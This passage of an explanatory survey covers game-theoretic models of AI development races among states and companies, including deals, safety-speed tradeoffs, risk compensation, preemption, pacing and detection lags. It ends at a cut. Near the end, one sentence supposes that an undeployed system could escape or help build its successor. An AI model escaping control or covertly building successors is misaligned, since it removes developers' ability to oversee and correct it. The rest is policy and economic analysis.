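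Patell and Guest study a related promise, that the United States would never use AI to threaten another country's survival. Breaking a public promise would damage its reputation, but that harm is small compared with the gain from dominating the world. A government that means well today may also change its mind or lose office before it is able to break the promise. Patell and Guest are more hopeful if rivals are unsure that a decisive advantage is possible or expect it to be temporary, because modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

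Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose that the frontrunner gradually share its technology in return for the laggard stopping its research. In their model, two states make useful AI discoveries, any of which may be the transformative one that ends the race. Each state that does research may also cause accidents that harm both. Under the deal, the frontrunner hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap between them stays the same, so the laggard could always start racing again if the frontrunner stopped sharing.

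The deal may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In Stafford and Trager's main example, a state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the transformative one. Winning is worth 1 in every later period and losing is worth -4. The deal holds only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If the laggard is one behind, it prefers to try to win. If it is three or more behind, the frontrunner is too confident to share.

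When the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1, the deal fails at every gap, because the frontrunner no longer fears losing enough to compensate the laggard for restraint. A larger advantage from winning can make restraint easier in this model, at least for the laggard, because it gives the frontrunner a reason to bargain, whereas in the RAND and Leuven models it only makes restraint harder.

Paying the laggard not to race can fail if the payment is in cash, even where payment in technology would work. If it paid in cash, the frontrunner would keep pulling ahead until the laggard was no longer a threat, and would then stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would race while it still had a chance.

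The deal reduces accidents because one state does research instead of two. But it does not make the frontrunner slow down, so by itself it would not delay the transformative discovery much. In the model, accidents are losses that both states survive, and a risk of extinction might change what either state would accept.

Stafford and Trager take the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Its drafters added the promise of technology after those states objected to giving up weapons for nothing. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons and only nine have them, though Stafford and Trager acknowledge that the protection of nuclear-armed allies also helped limit the number. For AI, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing resources and technology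 could attract less advanced countries to an agreement, and perhaps also leading countries that want a larger share of the world market.

### How large the leads are, and what they buy

By most published measures, the American lead over China in AI shrank during 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, put the performance gap at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3 percent in October.

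Such percentages can hide a large practical difference. If mistakes can't be corrected, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 100-step task 37 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 97 percent of the time will complete it only 5 percent of the time. *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), a column on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes a similar pattern. According to the column, Chinese models are close to American ones on short tasks and ahead in some areas, such as open models, but one to two years from catching up on long and complex programming work. That estimate is rough because the column relied largely on users' reports.

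The gap may also widen again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If stopping distillation would slow Chinese companies, this kind of copying has probably been helping them keep up.

Companies have even less reason than countries to expect a lasting lead. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese ones behind them, so a company that pulls ahead of one competitor still has many others to stay ahead of. Public models reflect these leads imperfectly, since a company can withhold its best system.

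A lead of a few months can bring a company extra sales and a country an early start on cyber defence. It could become decisive only if progress became extremely fast and the frontrunner used the time to stop its rivals from catching up. Using the lead for safety work would not reduce risk much either. If a system carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and safety work reduces that risk at the rate used in the earlier example, a nine-month delay lowers it to 16 percent. If safety work speeds up once the system exists, as Bostrom assumes, the risk falls to about 12 percent. In both cases, the frontrunner would have used its whole lead on safety and have no time left to dominate anyone.

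## How much precaution rivals give up in a race

Developers most often have to decide how careful to be, rather than whether to race or hold back. A laboratory can test a new system for a day, a month or a year, and every extra test slows the laboratory down. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman treat caution as a matter of degree and work out how much of it rivals give up to come first.

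### How skill, safety and enmity determine the danger

Each team in the 2013 model has a random skill level between 0 and µ (mu) and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. A safety level of 0.75, for example, leaves a 25 percent chance of a disaster that harms every team equally.

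A larger µ means that skill matters more compared with risk-taking. If µ is 0.5, the least skilled team can beat a fully cautious rival of any skill by dropping its own precautions. If µ is 10, carelessness rarely changes who wins.

Enmity, written e, is how much teams mind losing to each other. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When e is 0.2, measured against winning, a disaster is five times as bad as a rival's success.

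In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1.5, and neither knows anyone's skill, including its own. If both choose the same safety level, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/1.5, or 0.67 percentage points. Its AI works with probability s, so its chance of winning with an AI that works rises by 0.67 × s points. But the cut also makes a disaster one point more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers that chance by 0.5 points. Each team therefore keeps cutting safety until 0.67 × s equals 0.5, so s is 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25 percent. Both would do better if both were perfectly safe, since each would still win half the time and the AI would always work.

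When nobody knows anyone's skill, the risk is 1 − µ/(e × number of teams), or zero if that is negative. The paper's formulas give the following risks for this case and for two others in which teams know more.

| Race | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own skill | Teams know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead | 0% | 33% | 30% |
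| Enmity of 0.2 instead | 0% | 21% | 13% |
| Five teams instead | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| µ of 3 instead | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Lower enmity and a greater weight on skill both reduce the danger. Adding teams usually increases it. When nobody knows anyone's skill, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams compete. But one of five equal teams wins only a fifth of the time, so its own carelessness seldom harms it.

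The one exception is that more teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

More rivals also mean less caution in newer models of competing companies. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Gan finds that each laboratory has a stronger incentive to race when there are more of them, because each takes into account a smaller share of the danger its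 speed adds.

In the 2013 model, some team always builds the AI, so a cautious team may lose the race but cannot delay the AI for everyone. The model is therefore more useful for explaining how much safety teams give up in a race than whether a race will happen.

### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

A team that knows only its own skill can judge how likely it is to win. In the two-team example, it chooses a safety level equal to half its skill. A weak team expects to lose anyway, so it gives up little by being careless and gains some chance of winning. The most skilled team possible chooses 0.75, the same level every team chose when none knew even its own skill, and weaker teams choose less. The winner's skill averages 1, so its safety level averages 0.5 and the average risk is 50 percent.

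If both teams' skills are public, the danger depends on the gap between them. At an enmity of 1, the weaker team drops all its precautions, and the stronger one keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. If their skills are 1.2 and 1.0, the stronger team's safety level is 0.2 and the risk is 80 percent. The stronger team can be perfectly safe only if it leads by at least 1, which happens in about one race in nine.

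Teams become less careful, and the race more dangerous, when they learn how strong they or their rivals are. A team that might be strong has a lot to lose by being reckless, but one that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has less reason for caution. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call this an information hazard. They also find that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low, as in the second and third rows of the table.

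Emery-Xu and colleagues change the rule that the highest score always wins. In their model, a lead only improves a state's chances, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 in the score wins 55 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 88 percent of the time when it is 10. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which any lead always wins.

They agree with the 2013 paper that greater enmity never makes a race safer, and that states which know nobody's skill are at least as safe as states which know only their own. They disagree about the effect of making every state's skill public. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9 and µ is 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above 6, which means that a lead of 0.2 wins at least 77 percent of the time. In a less decisive race, public knowledge is safer, because states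 that are far apart in skill compete less and states that are close gain too little from skimping on safety. The 2013 paper's warning about openness therefore applies mainly to races with high enmity in which a small lead is likely to win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of its long-range missiles without proving that it had them, and the United States, believing it was far behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Credible information might have calmed that race. But the example is loose, because a country can build many missiles quickly without making them unsafe. The researchers also chose their cases to illustrate the model rather than to test it.

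A race is more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can also cause the disaster. In the two-team example, when nobody knows anyone's skill, the risk rises from 25 to about 63 percent if the winner's and loser's precautions count equally. A team's own precautions then protect its victory only half as well, and at an enmity of 1 it gains nothing by making its rival's victory safer.

Sharing a discovery has a different effect from only revealing that one has been made. In Gan's model, laboratories that immediately publish all their capability findings slow to the pace that is best for them collectively, because none can get ahead and each bears all the danger its research adds. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

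### When the laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models international races for risky technologies. Each state learns about a technology in three steps, and at the third it has mastered the technology and can use it without risk. At any time, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait.

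The trade-off between safety and performance is worse for a laggard. The laggard's newest and least understood weapon may be an older, familiar design for the frontrunner. In one of the paper's examples, deploying such a weapon carries an 11 percent risk of disaster for the laggard and a 1 percent risk for the frontrunner.

Suppose that each attempt to deploy it has a 14 percent chance of ending the race, by victory or disaster, and that knowledge grows too slowly to matter much. A frontrunner that keeps trying until the race ends then causes a disaster about 7 percent of the time (1/14), and a laggard that does so alone about 79 percent of the time (11/14). What they do depends on enmity, which again compares the loss from coming second with the loss from a disaster:

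- Below about 0.14, both wait until one of them has mastered the technology. Between equals, waiting means an even chance of losing, which is less bad than a 7 percent risk of disaster.
- Between about 0.14 and 0.77, the laggard holds back while the frontrunner uses the familiar version.
- Above about 0.77, the laggard gambles, because it would almost certainly lose otherwise. The total risk of disaster is then about 43 percent.

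If the gambling laggard caught up, it could deploy the same weapon at a risk of 1 percent instead of 11, and the total risk would fall to about 7 percent. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a desperate laggard that still has some hope of winning. If the laggard is too far behind to have a real chance, or does not much mind losing, it stays out, and the race would become more dangerous if it caught up.

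In the 2013 model, by contrast, a close race is the most dangerous kind when skills are public. A team that catches up in that model becomes a stronger competitor but learns nothing about safety, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model better knowledge makes the same performance safer. Which model fits AI better may depend on how the laggard catches up. A company that does its own research probably learns something about how its systems fail. The 2013 result may be the better guide if the company steals a finished AI model, because it then gains the performance without much of the understanding.

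### How safety gains turn into speed

Better safety tools may not make a race much safer, because rivals can use them to take more risk. Economists call this risk compensation. For example, a driver who feels safer wearing a seat belt may drive faster. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a breakthrough that lets every company make its AI safer at little cost. Several years later, the systems they deploy are as risky as before, because the companies have used the breakthrough to build more powerful ones.

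Whether this happens depends on what the tool does. In the two-team example with an enmity of 1, a µ of 1.5 and no knowledge of anyone's skill, a tool that halves how much each precaution slows a team would also halve what a team gains by skimping. Both teams would then choose perfect safety, and the risk would fall from 25 percent to zero.

Suppose instead that the tool halves the risk at every level of precaution. If the teams stayed as careful as before, the risk would fall to 12.5 percent. But cutting precautions now adds half as much risk and gains just as much speed, so both teams abandon all precautions and the risk rises to 50 percent. A second tool that halved the risk again would bring it back to 25 percent, because the teams would have no precautions left to give up.

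Modeling Cooperation calls the limit on how powerful a system companies can build the performance boundary. Companies already at this boundary cannot turn extra safety into more performance, so a safety improvement reduces the danger. Companies that have been holding back for safety's sake can use the improvement to move faster, so only a large improvement is certain to help. Modeling Cooperation adds that a safety tool is very unlikely to raise total risk in practice, because this requires restrictive assumptions, including that the tool works equally well at every level of performance. Competition would more plausibly cancel part of the benefit.

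Stafford and colleagues find a similar effect when states can wait. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and each deployment of a familiar version of the technology carries a 5 percent risk. The table shows what happens as the newest version becomes safer, assuming one state starts ahead and the states settle on the safest available equilibrium.

| Risk each time a state deploys its newest version | What the states do | Total risk of disaster |
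|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use the familiar version | 4% |
| 18% | Frontrunner uses the familiar version, laggard waits; if tied, both use the newest | 9% |
| 16% | Both use their newest version | 17% |
| 5% | Both use their newest version | 5% |

Cutting the risk of the newest version from 22 to 16 percent makes a disaster about four times as likely. Once both states have switched to their newest versions, further safety improvements help, but even a cut to 5 percent leaves the total risk slightly higher than at the start. When states are more hostile to each other, they are more willing to deploy dangerous versions anyway, so better safety tools are more likely to reduce the total risk.

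Companies can also keep racing when a rule forces them to devote more resources to safety. In Gan's model of a race between three laboratories, a common pace would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. Requiring each laboratory to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, instead of 5 percent, lowers the risk only to about 54 percent if they can still choose their own speed.

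Subsidies have a similar weakness. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that helping safety-conscious developers does not reliably make a race safer unless they are much more cautious than their competitors.

### When safety pays for one developer and when only for all

The models above assume that each actor calculates its best choice. Evolutionary models assume instead that developers copy whoever is doing well, so successful habits spread. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses this approach to distinguish races in which selfish developers become careful from races in which they do not.

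In one model, an unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one but has a probability p of losing everything. The first to finish takes the prize, and developers that finish together share it. If the race is short, the prize matters far more than income along the way.

Two safe developers get half the prize each. Two unsafe ones also get half each, s times as fast, but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Developers as a group are therefore better off being safe if

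p > 1 − 1/s.

Safety needs a higher risk than this to spread. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer that avoids disaster gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, so it collects three times as much on average, and s times as fast. If the two kinds of rival are equally common, safety is the more successful habit only if

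p > 1 − 1/(3s).

When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are 33 and 78 percent.

| Risk for an unsafe developer | Better for developers as a group | Habit that spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Speed | Speed |
| 33% to 78% | Safety | Speed |
| Above 78% | Safety | Safety |

Self-interest produces enough caution only in the last row. With more than two competitors, the risk must be even higher for safe behaviour to spread, because one unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others. Safe behaviour spreads much more easily in a very long race, where income along the way matters more than the distant prize. Han and colleagues find that developers in such a race can be more careful than is good for them.

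The results stay the same if a disaster also ruins the rival, because a safe developer that loses to an unsafe one already gets almost nothing. But the "group" in this model includes only the developers. If a disaster would also harm billions of other people, speed could be bad for humanity at risks far below 33 percent, even though every developer prefers it.

Developers may be able to discipline one another without a government. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues add developers that give up some of their own speed to slow down unsafe rivals, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. If this punishment can stop an unsafe rival completely, safe behaviour spreads at every risk above 33 percent, and the middle row no longer applies. However, the punisher stops too. Below 33 percent,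 punishment can hold back risk-taking that would have benefited the developers as a group.

The 2026 paper *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds developers that copy their rival's last move, some beginning safely and others unsafely. The model covers three levels of risk, one in each row of the table. When always developing unsafely carries a 10 percent risk, developers that do so fare best. At 60 percent, imitators that begin unsafely do best, and they stay unsafe when paired with each other. At 90 percent, imitators that begin safely do best.

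For this model, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) predicts that 99.2, 98.0 and 1.9 percent of choices are unsafe at the three risk levels. At a 60 percent risk, almost every predicted choice is unsafe, even though two developers that are always unsafe earn less than half as much on average as two that are always safe. The predictions are much less extreme when developers copy success less reliably and experiment more at random.

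## Preemption and mutual restraint over time

A developer that holds a system back today can still deploy it next year, when it may know more about what could go wrong. That gives waiting a value of its own, but only if rivals leave the developer time to benefit from it.

### Why uncertainty makes waiting worthwhile

Suppose a plant costs 100 to build, and in a year it will be worth either 180 or 60, with equal probability. Building now brings an expected gain of 20. A firm that waits a year, and then builds only if the plant is worth 180, gains 80 half the time, or 40 on average. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that is worth about 38 today, so the firm should wait even though building now would be profitable. If the plant were going to be worth either 130 or 110, waiting would be worth only about 19 today, and the firm should build now.

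Economists call the freedom to decide later a real option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) states the standard result that a firm should generally require more than a positive expected profit before making an irreversible investment with uncertain returns. The paper adds that waiting counts as an option only if the firm can actually act later and its possible losses in the meantime are limited. A rival can threaten the firm's ability to act later, and its losses may not be limited if somebody else causes a catastrophe that also harms firms that wait.

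Firms can also keep an option open by growing slowly. Koh models a technology that a firm cannot scale back, so a firm that expands cautiously this year can still stop at a low level if bad news arrives next year. If the news is good, the firm will have had a year of lower gains.

A developer could pause for safety research now or after building stronger models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that early research reduces risk over more of the development that follows, so the later pause is better only if stronger models make research more productive and early findings would go out of date. Even then, pausing may be too dangerous by that point. This qualifies Bostrom's advice to hurry to the advanced system and pause there.

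### When rivals wait together

Competition usually destroys much of the value of waiting. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002), two firms can each pay for research towards a patent that only one can win. The patent's value rises and falls unpredictably. Once a firm has started research, it has a fixed chance of success each year.

Suppose the interest rate is 5 percent, research has a 10 percent chance of success each year, and the patent's value has no upward or downward trend. A firm without rivals would break even if it started when the patent was worth 1.5 times the cost of the research. If the patent's value typically moves by 20 percent a year, that firm should wait, according to Weeds's formulas, until the patent is worth 2.8 times the cost. With a rival, one of the two firms starts at about 1.7 times the cost, because each fears that the other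 will start first.

The result can be the opposite when the patent's value is much more volatile. If it typically moves by 80 percent a year, a lone firm should wait until the patent is worth 12.4 times the cost, but two rivals can both wait until it is worth 20.7 times the cost. A firm that started sooner would have only a short time before its rival joined in at 9.7 times, so each holds back to avoid setting off a race. An early race is also an equilibrium, but both firms would do worse in it.

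Weeds finds that such mutual waiting is more likely when values are volatile, interest rates are high and research is slow to succeed. She compares the firms to distance runners who stay in a pack until one breaks away. The restraint is temporary and ends in a burst of research by both firms at once. If the firms cooperated fully, they would start one project earlier and add the second later.

Self-interest can thus produce long delays even in a winner-takes-all contest. But a firm in this model loses only what it spent on research, and other firms' failures cannot hurt it.

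### Why a larger catastrophe may not deter deployment

David Tan, a finance scholar, adds a shared catastrophe to a contest of this kind in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states can each deploy artificial general intelligence, and the first to do so ends the game. Deployment costs I. With probability s the system is safe, and the state that deployed it wins a prize V. Otherwise a disaster costs each state D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

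deploying first: s × V − (1 − s) × D − I

coming second: −(1 − s) × D.

The expected loss from disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Deploying first is better than coming second whenever

V > I/s.

This condition does not depend on the size of the catastrophe. Suppose that I is 1, s is 0.8 and D is 100. Each state then prefers leading to following once the prize exceeds 1.25. Deployment is worth the risk only if the first payoff is above zero, which requires a prize of more than (1 + 0.2 × 100)/0.8, or 26.25. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because states in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. In this model, a worse catastrophe widens the region. If D were 1,000, the upper end would rise to 251.25 while the lower end stayed at 1.25.

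Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state that refrains from a first strike survives because its rival also refrains, for fear of retaliation. Deterrence therefore works better as nuclear war becomes more destructive. Tan argues that a state that holds back in the AI race has no such protection, because its rival can deploy anyway and both will suffer if the system fails.

### What changes if both sides can wait

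The comparison between leading and following leaves out a third outcome, in which neither state deploys. If that outcome is worth zero to both, a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. With a prize of 10, deploying first is worth 8 − 20 − 1 = −13 and coming second is worth −20, so a state that expects its rival to deploy should try to deploy first. A state that expects its rival to wait should wait too, since zero is better than −13. Mutual waiting is therefore also an equilibrium wherever deployment has a negative value, which is everywhere in the suicide region.

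This makes the contest a trust game, and the size of the catastrophe matters again. Suppose each state has an even chance of being first if both try to deploy, so each can expect −16.5. A state should then wait if it thinks its rival is at least 21 percent likely to wait. That threshold would rise to 78 percent if D were 40 and fall to about 2 percent if D were 1,000. A larger catastrophe gives a state a stronger reason to wait unless it is certain its rival will deploy.

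Tan answers that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default, and that the RAND model describes an earlier stage, when countries can still choose whether to race. That distinction is fair, but it means the cancellation result assumes a rival that will deploy and does not show that rivals must end up in that position.

Mutual waiting is still fragile if both states expect deployment to become worthwhile. Suppose the prize is 10 and safety research is steadily lowering the 20 percent risk. Deployment becomes worthwhile when the risk falls to about 8 percent. A state that expects its rival to deploy then does better by deploying slightly earlier. At a risk of 9 percent, for example, a state loses 0.9 on average if it deploys first and 9 if it comes second. But the rival can reason in the same way and deploy earlier still. If either can deploy at any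 moment without warning, repeating this reasoning can lead both to deploy immediately, at a 20 percent risk, to avoid being second at a lower one.

The prospect of a safer system in a few years can thus make waiting for it harder to sustain. This happens because deployment in this model is a single step that ends the contest, so neither state can respond to the other's move.

### Liability, prize-sharing and verification

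Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is a private penalty that falls only on the state or firm that deploys, so it does not cancel out. In the example, a penalty of 100 for a system that fails would raise the preemption point from 1.25 to 26.25, the point at which deployment is worth its risk to the side that deploys. A penalty of 200 would raise it to 51.25, the point at which deployment is worth its risk to both sides together. To reach this higher point, the penalty must be twice D because two states suffer the disaster.

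Nobody could collect such a penalty after an existential catastrophe, so Tan proposes that developers post the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. In the example, a certain loss of 40 would deter as much as a 20 percent chance of losing 200. Tan concedes that no firm or state could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and regards smaller sums as a partial remedy.

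The other proposal is for the winner to share the prize. This works poorly unless the shares are almost equal. Giving the loser a quarter of the prize raises the preemption point only from 1.25 to 2.5, and giving the loser 40 percent raises it to 6.25. Raising it to 51.25 would require giving the loser about 49 percent.

Tan expects inspections to calm the early part of a race, because a state that knows its rival cannot deploy for years has time for safety work. Near the end, inspections could have the opposite effect, because a trailing state that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

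In Tan's model, a "warning shot" (a smaller disaster that alerts everybody to the danger) would also achieve little, because it would raise estimates of D, and D cancels out. It could even speed up developers who think they are safer than their rivals. But a warning shot could do more when mutual waiting is possible. If an accident raised both states' estimates of D from 40 to 100, each would need to be only 21 percent confident that the other will wait, down from 78 percent.

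### Pacing development by the progress of safety

AI companies compete mostly through many small advances rather than one decisive deployment. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can see and respond to each other's moves, and can change speed at any moment, from a complete stop to full speed.

Safety research sets a threshold that neither firm controls and that advances at a fraction g of the firms' full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the hazard rate may grow as that firm gets further ahead of safety. The less advanced firm's capability does not affect the danger.

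A firm's progress at full speed raises its own profits at a continuous rate α (alpha) and lowers its rival's at a continuous rate β (beta). If α is 2 a year and β is 1, a firm that races for a year while its rival stands still increases its profits more than sevenfold and reduces its rival's to 37 percent of their previous level. If both race, each firm's profits grow at the net rate α − β = 1, which multiplies them by about 2.7 in a year.

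Now let g be 0.5, so that firms that pace themselves by safety research develop at half speed. Their profits grow at 0.5 instead of 1. The extra growth from racing together is therefore

(1 − g) × (α − β) = 0.5.

A steady hazard lowers expected profits at a rate equal to the hazard. Joint racing is therefore more profitable than joint pacing if its hazard is below 0.5 a year, and less profitable if it is above. Below this cutoff, no agreement to keep pacing can last, because a firm can always break away and race alone, facing the same danger as in a joint race and earning at least as much.

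The upper cutoff comes from what a firm gains by its own speed when the rival's behaviour stays the same. Racing instead of pacing then adds

(1 − g) × α = 1.0

to the growth of its profits. The rival's progress drops out because it hurts the firm equally in both cases. When the hazard is above 1.0, a frontrunner does better to pace for a while even if the laggard will always race. Between the cutoffs, each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing, but a frontrunner that expects its rival to race forever will race too. This middle range is another trust game.

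| Hazard while racing | Chance of disaster in a year | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 39% | Racing |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 39% to 63% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Above 63% | Pacing |

If the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard under which racing would be just as profitable.

The result in the last row is weaker than it looks because it depends on a firm that is ahead being able to remove the danger by slowing down. If two firms are exactly level and only one slows down, the other stays at the frontier and the danger is unchanged. The theorem shows that firms would not always race when the hazard is above 1.0, but not that two level firms already racing would stop.

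### Why a frontrunner may let the laggard catch up

In the pacing equilibrium, the laggard races until it catches up, while the frontrunner keeps to the safety threshold. The frontrunner gives up its lead because the laggard will agree to pace only once they are equal. After that, both can grow without danger.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples compares the frontrunner's payoffs from racing and waiting. The effective hazard is 0.9, and the frontrunner starts on the threshold with a lead that the laggard can close in about ten weeks. If the frontrunner races, its expected future profits are worth 0.345 times its current yearly profit. If it waits and the laggard paces after catching up, they are worth 0.370. If it waits and the laggard keeps racing, they are worth only 0.340, because the frontrunner has lost its lead in exchange for a few weeks of safety. The frontrunner should therefore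 wait if it thinks the laggard is more than about 17 percent likely to pace after catching up. The profit values are small because the example uses a discount rate of 300 percent a year.

Pacing is much harder to establish when capabilities are above the threshold. The firms then have to stop completely until safety research catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. With a steady hazard of 0.7 and the same discount rate, two evenly matched firms would stop only if safety could catch up within about 26 days. At a discount rate of 110 percent, they would stop for up to three months. If safety is further behind, they keep racing, although both would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

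When the danger grows during a race, a more patient firm has more reason to favour pacing, because it gives more weight to the worse hazards that come later. In the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, halving the discount rate to 150 percent would raise the effective hazard to about 1.26, above the upper cutoff. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, patience does not affect the cutoffs.

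Faster safety research also favours pacing, because firms that keep to its speed give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2. But safety work that makes racing less dangerous without moving the threshold faster can have the opposite effect. With g still at 0.5, if such work lowered the hazard of racing from 0.6 to 0.4, pacing would stop being an equilibrium. Firms that had been safe would start a race with a 33 percent yearly chance of disaster.

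### How the threat of a new race sustains restraint

Firms between the cutoffs can also keep each other pacing with a grim trigger, the threat to race forever once either firm stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that this works whenever joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. The threat is credible because racing is each firm's best reply to a rival that races. It is also the harshest threat available, since no firm can be forced to earn less than it would in a joint race.

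A country that breaks the truce in RAND's repeated game may win before its rival can respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival responds at once, so a firm that speeds up gains no lead. In both models, restraint depends on how much a country or firm can gain before its rivals react.

The most profitable form of cooperation is not always the safest. Patient firms in the middle range can sometimes earn more by taking turns to develop beyond the threshold than by pacing. Both firms then prefer taking turns, even though it brings back some risk of disaster.

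### How hidden progress undermines restraint

AI companies use some of their models internally before the public sees them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A rival can observe the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to produce profits and danger.

A firm that secretly speeds up can race until its rival notices, and it keeps the resulting lead even if the rival races from then on. A longer detection lag means a larger lead, and beyond a certain length cheating is in the firm's interest. With α at 2, β at 1, g at 0.5 and a discount rate of 300 percent, the formula gives the following limits for a steady hazard.

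| Hazard while racing | Chance of disaster in a year | Longest lag at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 42% | 15 days |
| 0.7 | 50% | 72 days |
| 0.9 | 59% | 7 months |
| 1.0 or more | 63% or more | Any length |

Firms that are more patient can tolerate more secrecy. At a discount rate of 110 percent and a hazard of 0.7, the longest lag they can tolerate is about nine months instead of 72 days. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag and level of danger, so openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

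Firms therefore have a selfish reason to reveal their internal progress if their rivals do the same, and independent evaluators working inside the companies could make these disclosures believable. The model may understate the problem because it assumes that a system is harmless until it is deployed. If a system could escape or help build its successor before deployment, rivals would be exposed to a danger they could not see.

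### When a stop cannot be undone

Openness has a more mixed effect in a companion model from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published two months earlier. Each firm can only race or stop for good. The danger comes from pushing the frontier into unknown territory, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If both are rational and immediately see when the other stops, they never push the technology past the point where, for a firm whose rival has already stopped, the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit.

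This result can fail if firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. In the paper's main example, the hazard is 1.0 a year while a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of only 0.5, so both would gain by stopping at once. But a firm that stops first falls behind, and remains in danger, until its rival notices. If noticing takes more than 15 years on average, racing until a disaster occurs is an equilibrium.

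Mutual restraint is harder when firms doubt that their rivals are rational. Suppose each firm believes there is only an 8 percent chance that the other is rational, and that an irrational firm would never stop. The firms could agree to stop on the same day, or one could stop first and hope that the other follows. If firms learn sooner what their rivals have done, an agreement to stop together is harder to keep, because a firm loses little by racing on briefly to check that its rival has stopped. But stopping first becomes easier, because a rational rival will follow sooner.

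At this low level of trust, a common stopping date is an equilibrium if news takes three years on average. If news takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only if news arrives faster than that. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm when rivals hardly trust each other, though the range of delays that makes disaster inevitable disappears with somewhat more trust.

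The paper also covers a danger that remains after development stops. In that case, stopping only spares a firm the extra danger that further progress would add. Suppose the discount rate is 10 percent and another year of development would permanently add 2 percentage points to the yearly hazard. If the hazard is already 5 percent, a firm should stop unless that year would raise its profits by more than about 13 percent. If the hazard is already 30 percent, the threshold falls to 5 percent. Firms that already face a severe danger have less future profit to protect, and so less reason to avoid making it worse.

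### Why the models reach different conclusions

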